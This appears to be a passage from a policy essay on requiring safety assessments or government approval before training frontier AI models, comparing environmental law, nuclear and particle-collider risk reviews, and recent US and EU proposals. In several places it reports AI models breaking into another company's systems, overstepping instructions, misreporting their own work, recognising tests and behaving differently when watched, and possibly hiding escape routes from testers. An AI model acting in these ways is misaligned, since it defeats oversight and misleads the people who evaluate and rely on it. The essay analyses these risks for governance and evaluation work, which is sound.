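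An official then decides, and may approve a harmful project, because the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", as the Supreme Court put it in 1989. That case concerned a ski resort that the Forest Service wanted to allow in Washington State. The court said the service would not have broken the Act even if approving the resort had meant losing the entire local herd of mule deer.

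Opponents can challenge the study in court. In 1984 a federal judge stopped University of California scientists from releasing genetically modified bacteria because the National Institutes of Health had approved the experiment without properly assessing its environmental effects. The scientists hoped the bacteria would protect potato plants from frost. They carried out the experiment in 1987, after further review. Under the Act, the judge could require a better study but could not permanently forbid the experiment.

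A duty to assess impacts can cause a long delay even if it forbids nothing. Between 2010 and 2018, a full environmental impact statement in the United States took four and a half years on average. In 2023 Congress set a two-year limit, which agencies can extend. By comparison, training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months.

### A study or a permission

Most people who propose prior review of AGI want the reviewer to have the power to stop a project, which the environmental law does not provide. The board that Yampolskiy and Fox propose could ban a project, and Amodei and the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill want a public authority to be able to refuse approval. Stanford's review of grant proposals is closer to the environmental model, although the panel's advice can now affect which proposals get funded.

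Requiring companies only to study the risks of AGI has some advantages. Officials would not have to agree on a tolerable risk of extinction before they could start, and a company that had published a forecast of harm could not later claim that nobody had foreseen it. That would matter to voters and to a court hearing a negligence claim. But a company that believed a rival would build AGI anyway could report a 10 per cent chance of extinction and still begin training. If the arguments about irreversible harm and missing consent are right, they support giving officials the power to refuse permission.

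### Assessments that already exist for AI

Governments have designed several impact assessments for AI, mostly to protect people from unfair decisions. The European Union's AI Act will require a fundamental-rights impact assessment from certain organisations that use high-risk systems. These organisations must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

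Canadian federal departments that automate decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit, answer a questionnaire of about a hundred questions. The resulting score places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, including review by outside experts and a final decision by a human.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a method called HUDERIA in 2024. People who use the method analyse the context, consult the people affected, assess the risks and plan how to reduce them. They rate possible harm partly by whether anyone could reverse it, and any assessment of AGI should do the same.

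| Assessment | Who carries it out | Does it apply before training? | Can it end in refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fundamental-rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | No, it comes before first use | No, the user sends the results to a regulator and may go ahead |
| Canada's algorithmic impact assessment | Federal departments | Sometimes, as it starts with the design, but a department may use a model that already exists | Yes, at the top two levels, where the department's head or a cabinet committee must approve the system |
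| Council of Europe's HUDERIA | Any government or company that chooses to | It can, as it starts with planning | Only if its users decide to stop, because the method is not binding |

A private company could train a frontier model without completing any of these assessments. Separate EU rules require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic" risks. But OpenAI's *frontier governance framework*, written to comply with EU and Californian law, applies its assessment process to models that the company has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally.

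Older forms of research oversight have a similar gap. University review boards leave out the wider effects of research, and NeurIPS asked about them only after the work was finished. Prunkl and colleagues point out that research funders consider wider effects early, but mainly the good ones. An AGI assessment would have to consider the wider harms as well as the benefits before the work began.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

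Scientists have had to forecast more than once whether an experiment might destroy the world. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released would heat the surrounding air, and the reaction might spread across the planet. Physicists had already ruled this out by the time Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it before the first test in July 1945, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

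The 1946 report by Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin sets out the calculation. The reaction could spread only if each newly heated region of air produced energy faster than it lost it. The main loss is radiation from hot electrons, which escapes through the transparent air. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed a reaction rate close to the maximum the size of the nuclei would allow, and a high energy release from each reaction.

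Even on those assumptions, energy losses exceeded energy gains. The margin was narrowest at roughly 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. Only a bomb far larger than any then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature. In a fireball that large, another process would drain even more energy from the electrons.

This is a persuasive way to assess an untried experiment, because the physicists did not need to know the reaction rate, only that it could not exceed a certain value. But they still had to include every important process, which weapons designers at the same laboratory later failed to do. The Castle Bravo test of 1954 released the energy of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the predicted 4 to 8 million, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that the designers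 understood the underlying theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients.

### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider, built by the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, makes protons collide at very high energies. Before it started in 2008, some people feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that might convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind. CERN had published a safety review in 2003 and then asked five physicists to update it. Their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) again found no danger.

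Their main argument relies on cosmic rays, particles from space that constantly strike the Earth. Over its planned lifetime, each of the collider's two main detectors would record about 10^17 proton collisions. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays have hit the Earth with at least as much collision energy since it formed. The Earth has therefore already survived the equivalent of the whole experiment about 100,000 times.

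The comparison is weakened by a difference in speed. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues answer that physicists expect such black holes to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. No experiment had directly detected this process, so they also consider black holes that do not evaporate. If these carried an electric charge, the Earth and the Sun would have stopped those made by cosmic rays, and both have survived. Very dense stars would have stopped even uncharged ones. Any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars long ago, but astronomers can still see such stars.

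Critics have stronger complaints about how CERN conducted the reviews. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that the safety argument kept changing. Physicists' assurances from 1999 turned out to be substantially mistaken, the 2003 review relied on evaporation, and physicists added the argument about dense stars in 2008. They could have been correcting themselves or looking for reasons to support a decision already made. John Ellis, the first-named author of the 2008 review, said two years later that the reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion".

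The reviewers were not independent either. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) says all five came from CERN's own theory division, though the current version of the review lists one of them at a Russian institute. CERN did not claim the 2008 group was independent. None of this makes the physics wrong, and the collider has operated for years without causing a disaster. But an assessment by people who consider the answer obvious will convince few skeptics.

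Two opponents who feared the collider might destroy the Earth sued in Hawaii in 2008, arguing that American environmental law required the US government to complete an impact statement before helping to pay for it. The law requires a statement only for a major federal action, however severe the possible harm. The judge dismissed the case because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost and did not control the project, so its involvement did not qualify.

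### When the argument itself may be wrong

A report that puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion gives the probability of disaster if its reasoning is sound. Ord and colleagues write the full probability as

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument contains a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

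Serious flaws in safety arguments are not rare. One argument for an earlier American collider used about 30 steps of reasoning to estimate that the risk from strangelets was below two in a billion for each year of operation. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument gave too much weight to the Earth's survival, which is weaker evidence of safety than it seems because nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so the mistake did no harm.

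Ord and colleagues thought that the 2008 review should not be the final word on CERN's collider, although they praised it for using several arguments that would each still hold if another failed. They anticipated the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answered that no known mechanism connects pencils to catastrophe, so dropping the pencil seems no more dangerous than holding it.

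The same correction applies to a developer who claims that a planned AGI has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. If the argument for that claim has a 10 per cent chance of being badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 5 per cent, the overall risk is about 0.5 per cent. These figures are invented, but the developer would need to be almost certain of the argument to put the overall risk near one in a million.

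### What physics supplied

An AGI assessor has no method as good as those physicists used to assess two earlier dangers. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could judge whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere by comparing the energy produced with the energy lost. CERN's physicists could point to natural collisions more energetic than those in their collider.

The closest thing to a theory of how an unbuilt model will perform is scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall as developers add data and computation. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final error from models that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation. But developers cannot tell from such a forecast whether a model will be able to design a virus or will deceive its users.

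An earlier model is not a reliable guide to how its successor will behave either. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it behaved worse in some respects than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a newspaper report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems describes the newer model as less honest about what it had done and more willing to go beyond its instructions.

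Assuming the worst, as the Los Alamos physicists did, does not help much in assessing AGI. The physicists could exaggerate the reaction rate and still find a margin of safety. An AGI assessor who assumes at every step that the model is hostile, can hide its intentions and can escape will always predict a catastrophe. To reach any other answer, she needs evidence for relaxing one of these assumptions. People are the only natural example of general intelligence, but they are a limited guide because they cannot quickly make many copies of themselves.

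*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that weak evidence does not excuse anyone from making an estimate. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers without large statistical trials to rely on had warned against launching in cold weather. Assessors often have to draw rough and disputed probabilities from experts' judgement, because going ahead without an estimate is also a choice. The paper denies that this lets anyone block a project by imagining a huge but absurdly unlikely disaster, since the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. This is a good reason to write the assessment, but not to expect two honest assessors to agree. Assessors of a system that does not yet exist also may not know which part could fail, whereas the Challenger engineers were worried about a particular seal.

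### How much clean trials can show

Without a theory, a developer might try to show that a system is safe by testing it many times. Suppose it fails in a fraction p of its uses. The chance that it passes n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. Testers commonly take the largest p that would still give a clean record one time in 20 as the upper limit. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

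p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about 3 million clean trials. If each takes an hour, they will need 342 years, or about four months with 1,000 copies of the system running at once. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

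Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. At that rate, a model that carried out 10 million tasks a day would fail about ten times a day. This might be acceptable if the failures were spelling mistakes, but not if they were attempts by the model to copy itself onto somebody else's servers.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and represent the conditions of real use. Three hundred versions of the same question are closer to one trial than to 300. The larger problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. After 3,000 clean trials, the testers will conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. But only the 300 trials the model did not recognise are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the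 limit should be 1 per cent. The testers cannot make this correction unless they know how often the model recognised a test. If it always does, running more trials will not help them estimate the failure rate in real use.

Models have been able to tell tests from real use fairly well for some time. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave leading models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a random test above a random real conversation 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. OpenAI now says that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds at which this would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. This is sensible, but it works only if developers can detect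 when a model recognises a test, and the model might not mention it.

Nobody can run repeated trials of a catastrophe that ends humanity. Ord and colleagues suggest checking a risk estimate against smaller and more common accidents. Before training a model, a developer could predict how often it will try to leave its sandbox, then compare the prediction with the number of attempts. If the model tries 50 times as often as predicted, nobody should trust the same assessment's estimate of extinction risk.

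### Safety cases before training

Experts supported risk assessment well before AI companies adopted anything like a safety case for training. In spring 2023, Schuett and colleagues sent 50 statements about good practice to 92 experts in AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 51 who replied, 98 per cent agreed that companies should assess risks before deploying a model, and a majority agreed that they should also do so before training one.

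Respondents were less supportive of telling anyone outside the company. The proposal to notify a government before deployment was among the five with the lowest average support, and only about 42 per cent agreed that companies should notify one another. Agreeing that companies should assess risks also did not commit anyone to stopping if the results were bad. The researchers chose respondents partly for their knowledge of AGI safety, and half finished the survey in 11 minutes or less.

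*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Development includes designing and training the system.

In August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back its largest planned run for longer while it used smaller-scale training to gather evidence about the models' behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Testing at a smaller scale first makes better use of evidence than a single forecast, as long as the smaller runs resemble the large one.

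On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" and accepts that safety cases for AI may not be able to match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

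These vetoes are stronger than anything in American environmental law, where an impact study never obliges an official to reject a project. However, all these managers work for OpenAI, and thezvi would extend the veto to the board and technical staff. He also worries about relying on a list of known dangers, since a sufficiently advanced system might cause harm in a way nobody had listed. He thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if the company followed them fully, but doubts they would amount to a safety case for such a system.

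By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes how the company has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment so that engineers can find and close the gaps. As with other tests, a model could deceive the testers, in this case by hiding an escape route to keep it open.

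OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, which normally follows pretraining. By then the developer has a model to examine, which provides much better evidence than any forecast. But the managers are then deciding what to do with a system that already exists. To compare building the system with not building it, someone would have to write the impact assessment months earlier, with much less evidence.

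## Approval by a public authority

An approval regime forbids an activity until a public authority permits it. Under American law, for example, nobody may start building a nuclear power station without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the owner needs the commission's agreement again before loading fuel. For a frontier model, the equivalent steps would be starting the training run and deploying the finished model.

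Legislators often settle for rules weaker than a requirement for prior approval. A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish a safety plan or report an accident, but the developer may continue whatever the plan or report reveals. An audit rule requires the developer to let an examiner check its work, but a finding of serious problems has no legal effect unless another rule gives it one. If officials have only a power to block, the developer may proceed unless an official blocks the project.

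An approval requirement differs from a power to block mainly in what happens when officials do nothing. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials do not respond, the merger can go ahead, and if they object, they have to persuade a judge to stop it. At a nuclear site, a company cannot build until it has persuaded officials to approve. Of the main AI proposals before American legislators, only the Sanders–Casar bill clearly works like the nuclear rules.

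### A charter and a department

Under that bill, a company building advanced AI would need a federal charter and would have to open its systems, staff and facilities to regulators, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to approve each advanced model before its public release. Development of the most powerful systems would stop until the department was fully staffed and had written its rules. People who broke the ban on superintelligence could go to prison for up to 20 years, and their companies could lose their charters and have to hand over their technology to be destroyed.

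The charter is the closest any of these bills comes to requiring permission to train, because a company without one could not lawfully build advanced AI. But it licenses the company rather than each training run, so after the pause a chartered company might not need further approval until it wanted to release something. The new agency might still be able to add a check before training, because the summary by Sanders and Casar gives it the job of monitoring models "at all stages of the lifecycle". The summary sets no compute threshold for "advanced" AI and leaves the safety standard to the agency's rules.

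Sanders had already taken a similar approach in March 2026, in a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop the construction of AI data centres. According to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, that moratorium would end only when Congress passed AI legislation that expressly lifted it. If Congress deadlocked, the moratorium would continue indefinitely.

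### Two bills that stop short of approval

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing system for advanced AI in 2023, but their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require less. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. Anyone who deployed such a model without taking part would pay a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

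The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to take part in the testing programme but sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that failed every test. The department would use the results to recommend a permanent system to Congress, with options as drastic as nationalisation if superintelligence seemed likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill would not restrict a company's use of its own model.

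The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), now before the U.S. House of Representatives, also covers internal use. Its main sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the bill grew out of their much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours of its release.

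The FRONTIER Act places more duties on larger developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it at release and tell the government about serious incidents. A company that has earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must hire a government-licensed verifier, which decides whether the company's precautions are good enough.

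A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, with no upper limit on that risk. Suppose a verifier values the benefits at $500 billion and a human life at $13 million, roughly the figure American transport officials use. A 5 per cent chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people then has an expected cost of $6.5 billion, so the model passes easily.

After a bad assessment, the company could continue unless the Secretary of Commerce found that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and issued an emergency order. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without human oversight, or a model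 evading control.

Suppose a verifier finds on 1 March that a model still in training has been placing copies of itself on other companies' servers, and decides that a catastrophe could follow at any time. The verifier has 72 hours to alert the Secretary. The Secretary issues a provisional order on 5 March, and can do so without warning the company if the danger is urgent enough. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it. It can halt both training and use of the model, and it also covers later models trained largely on that model's output.

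The company may ask for a hearing, where the Secretary has to show "adequate evidence". The company cannot go to court until the Secretary issues a final order, except on constitutional grounds. The provisional order lapses by 19 April. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding each time. Defying an order costs up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so willfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

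The FRONTIER Act would therefore give the government considerable power over training without requiring anyone to get permission to train. It would also forbid every other federal official, including the President, from using any other means to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, argues that the government would learn of many events but could act only on large ones. A developer would have to report a model that escaped its control even if it did no damage, but the Secretary would have to foresee 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses to stop the work. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the Secretary could have argued that models able to enter one company's systems might enter a hospital's next, and OpenAI could have replied that no such attack was imminent. Because the threshold applies to single incidents,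 a model could also commit 10,000 unrelated frauds of $1 million each, $10 billion in total, without coming near it.

### Anthropic's proposals, June to November

Until 2026 Anthropic asked legislators mainly for disclosure rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, Amodei explains that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He thought the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had since removed much of that uncertainty, and he now wanted rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

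Under Amodei's proposal, a government agency or an authorised private firm would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse the model's release. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism, and accepted that stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material.

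The comparison with aviation makes Anthropic's framework sound stricter than it is. An airliner may not carry passengers until the FAA has certified it, so it cannot enter service if the FAA does nothing. The framework made testing compulsory and let the government block deployment, but it did not require developers to wait for certification before releasing a model. It also gave the government no power to block anything before deployment. An unreleased model can do harm farther away than a prototype aircraft, which endangers its crew and the people beneath it. OpenAI's models broke into another company before their release.

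In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would let the government block only models capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing at least $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report such a danger, and the developer could pay them. Commerce would then have to present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other federal body could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

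The thresholds are close to those in the FRONTIER Act, but that bill lets the Secretary stop a model before defending the decision. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could stay on sale while lawyers prepared the case. TechSpot's list of grounds for blocking a model also leaves out automated research, which is the fourth danger in the June framework and contributes most to the danger of internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill represented the June framework.

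Amodei's five principles of 30 November go well beyond the October draft. The authorities could block training and internal use as well as release whenever a model reached a set level of ability without matching safeguards. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out the tests. States could pass stricter laws than Congress, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm they negligently caused, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Mynavi News. The October draft, by contrast, would have overridden certain state laws.

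Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research group LawAI, liked the November essay but did not believe it. Common Dreams (2026) quotes him as saying that the October draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, and that it did none of what the essay recommends. He expects the company to keep opposing strong laws, though he says he would love to be wrong. Amodei calls the principles "an early outline", and they do not specify which agency would decide or how much evidence it would need. Bullock suggests that someone write the essay's ideas into a strong bill, so that Anthropic would have to support or oppose it publicly.

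Two other critics, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, reject the whole approach. They argue that judging models one at a time will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, and that companies would then carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". If they are right, the Sanders–Casar bill has the same weakness after its pause ends, because the new department would use the same tests to approve models. An approval regime still lets officials refuse a model when the tests are inconclusive, whereas a power to block requires them to prove danger.

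Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he adds that rules only rich laboratories can afford to follow would let those laboratories write the rules. His complaint about officials is overstated, since Amodei did ask for safeguards against arbitrary decisions, though he designed none. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

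### What a waiting period would do

Amodei compares his proposed wait of 60 to 90 days to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Suppose each model helps to build the next from the start, and building takes *b* days. With a wait of *w* days between generations, the number of generations a year is

365 / (*b* + *w*)

If building a model takes 120 days, developers can produce about three generations a year without a wait and 1.7 with a 90-day wait. If AI cuts the building time to 30 days, the same wait reduces the number from twelve a year to three. So the rule would restrain development most when self-improvement was fastest. Even if building took no time, a 90-day wait would limit developers to about four generations a year, a 60-day wait to about six, and Anthropic's own 14-day trial period to 26. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put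 'speed limit' on AI* reports Amodei's argument that even a short delay prevents a new model from immediately working on its successor.

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, told TechCrunch that these waits were "too fast" and would not prevent progress from accelerating dramatically. The formula partly supports his objection because it limits how often new models join the research but not how much each one improves. Older models could also keep working during the wait. And since the rule would apply only to models with greatly increased abilities, a company might avoid it by dividing one large improvement into several small ones.

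The waiting period works like the merger rules. Unless the agency extends it or uses its separate power to block, the company may use the model on day 61 or 91 even if nobody in government has looked at it.

### The law already in force

No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a company to get permission before training a frontier model. An October 2023 executive order required American developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

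The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so the notice may be due before training ends. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, tell the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or remove it from the European market. But the model may go on sale without the Commission's approval, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before the model goes on sale.

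American states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, published before California's SB 53 passed, lists the bill's main duties as publishing safety policies, disclosing risk analyses, reporting incidents within 15 days and protecting whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have required developers to prepare a safety plan and a means of shutting a model down before training it, and later to hire outside auditors, but not to get the state's permission.

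The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new disclosure, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Trahan's office, names the California and New York laws and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. If Congress passed the bill and the Commerce Department enforced it weakly, those states could no longer make up for the weak enforcement.

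China comes closer to requiring approval. Companies that offer generative AI to the public there must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities, who test models before accepting them. Officials are concerned mainly with political content. The 2023 rules exempt research that developers do not offer to the public, so developers do not need permission to train a model.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires each country that joins to assess whether it needs "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could meet this requirement by considering a moratorium and deciding against it. The clause does little to restrain training because it concerns uses of AI, and the convention mostly excludes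 research on systems not yet available for use.

| Rule or proposal | Who decides | What triggers review | Stage covered | Standard of proof | If the authority is silent | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | New federal department | Building or releasing "advanced" AI | Company charter, then release; development stops until rules exist | Left to the department | No release | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of charter and technology |
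| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Nobody; the Energy Department only tests | More than 10^26 operations | Release | None; taking part is enough | A developer that cooperates may release | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk from a model above 10^26 operations | Training, internal use and release | Secretary must show "adequate evidence" | Work continues | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison |
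| Anthropic's October draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Evaluator's report of a catastrophic risk | Release | Commerce must persuade the judge | Release goes ahead | Not reported |
| Amodei's November principles | Unnamed authority | Unacceptable risk, or ability without matching safeguards | Training, internal use and release | Not specified | Work continues after any waiting period | Not specified |
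| EU AI Act | European Commission | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Mainly models on the EU market | Serious, substantiated concern before ordering risk reduction | Sale continues | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | More than 10^26 operations | Publication at release; incident reports | None | Release goes ahead | Up to $1 million per violation |

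### Capture by the companies

Capture means a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. When Amodei made his June proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. A costly approval process could do that, because only a large company can spare fifty people to deal with officials.

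The FRONTIER Act's tiers reduce this danger by reserving the most expensive duties for the largest companies, but they create another because the higher tiers require both high spending and high revenue. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build a superintelligence without selling other products first. A company like that could spend $20 billion on training, have almost no revenue, and fall into the lowest tier. If it released nothing, it would publish no reports. The Secretary could still stop it in an emergency but would be less likely to hear of one. Anthropic's June thresholds, which require high revenue or high spending, would cover such a company.

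Companies would also hire their own verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, as the Gujarat factories once hired their auditors. To counter this, the bill would set rules on conflicts of interest, require an annual government report on the verifiers' independence, and revoke the licences of verifiers that approve unsafe models. But it would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so a careless verifier would risk little beyond its licence.

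Aviation, Amodei's model for regulation, shows that regulatory capture can happen even under a real approval regime. The FAA had long let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. It certified the 737 MAX in 2017, and two of the planes crashed within two years, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators found that Boeing had withheld important information about the flight-control software. American officials had to ground the aircraft for 20 months after the second crash, which is a reason to keep the power to block a technology even when it needs approval first.

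### Definitions and staff

Casar told reporters that his bill would also ban AI that builds AI and any model that could help someone design a nuclear or biological weapon, deceives people, or tries to escape human control. Current models sometimes claim to have finished work they have not done. If that counts as deception, the ban would remove products that millions of people use. Casar promises that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", so he presumably means something narrower. The legal definition would have to specify how serious or frequent the deception must be.

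The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold is flawed because officials may raise it by regulation but may not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. None of the bill's duties, including emergency orders, would apply to a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations until Congress changed the law.

Every regime also needs people who can evaluate a frontier model. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, examines a framework that would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. The rule would therefore ensure evaluation before release only when CAISI had the staff and tools to finish on time. The institute thinks a government team could be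 faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover.

The workload could still be heavy. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. If reviewing each model took one team 30 days, the government would need three or four teams for Google alone.

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a shortage of staff would prolong the pause, which lasts until the department is fully staffed. A president who disliked AI could therefore extend the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who wanted to end it could quickly fill them with people who would approve everything. Senators could refuse to confirm the department's leaders, but that would also prolong the pause.

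### After the November elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November, which improves the prospects for regulation, though most of them have not endorsed a ban. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* entry lists the bill as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it or on the Sanders–Casar bill before early December. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump has said he will not stifle AI, and he could veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

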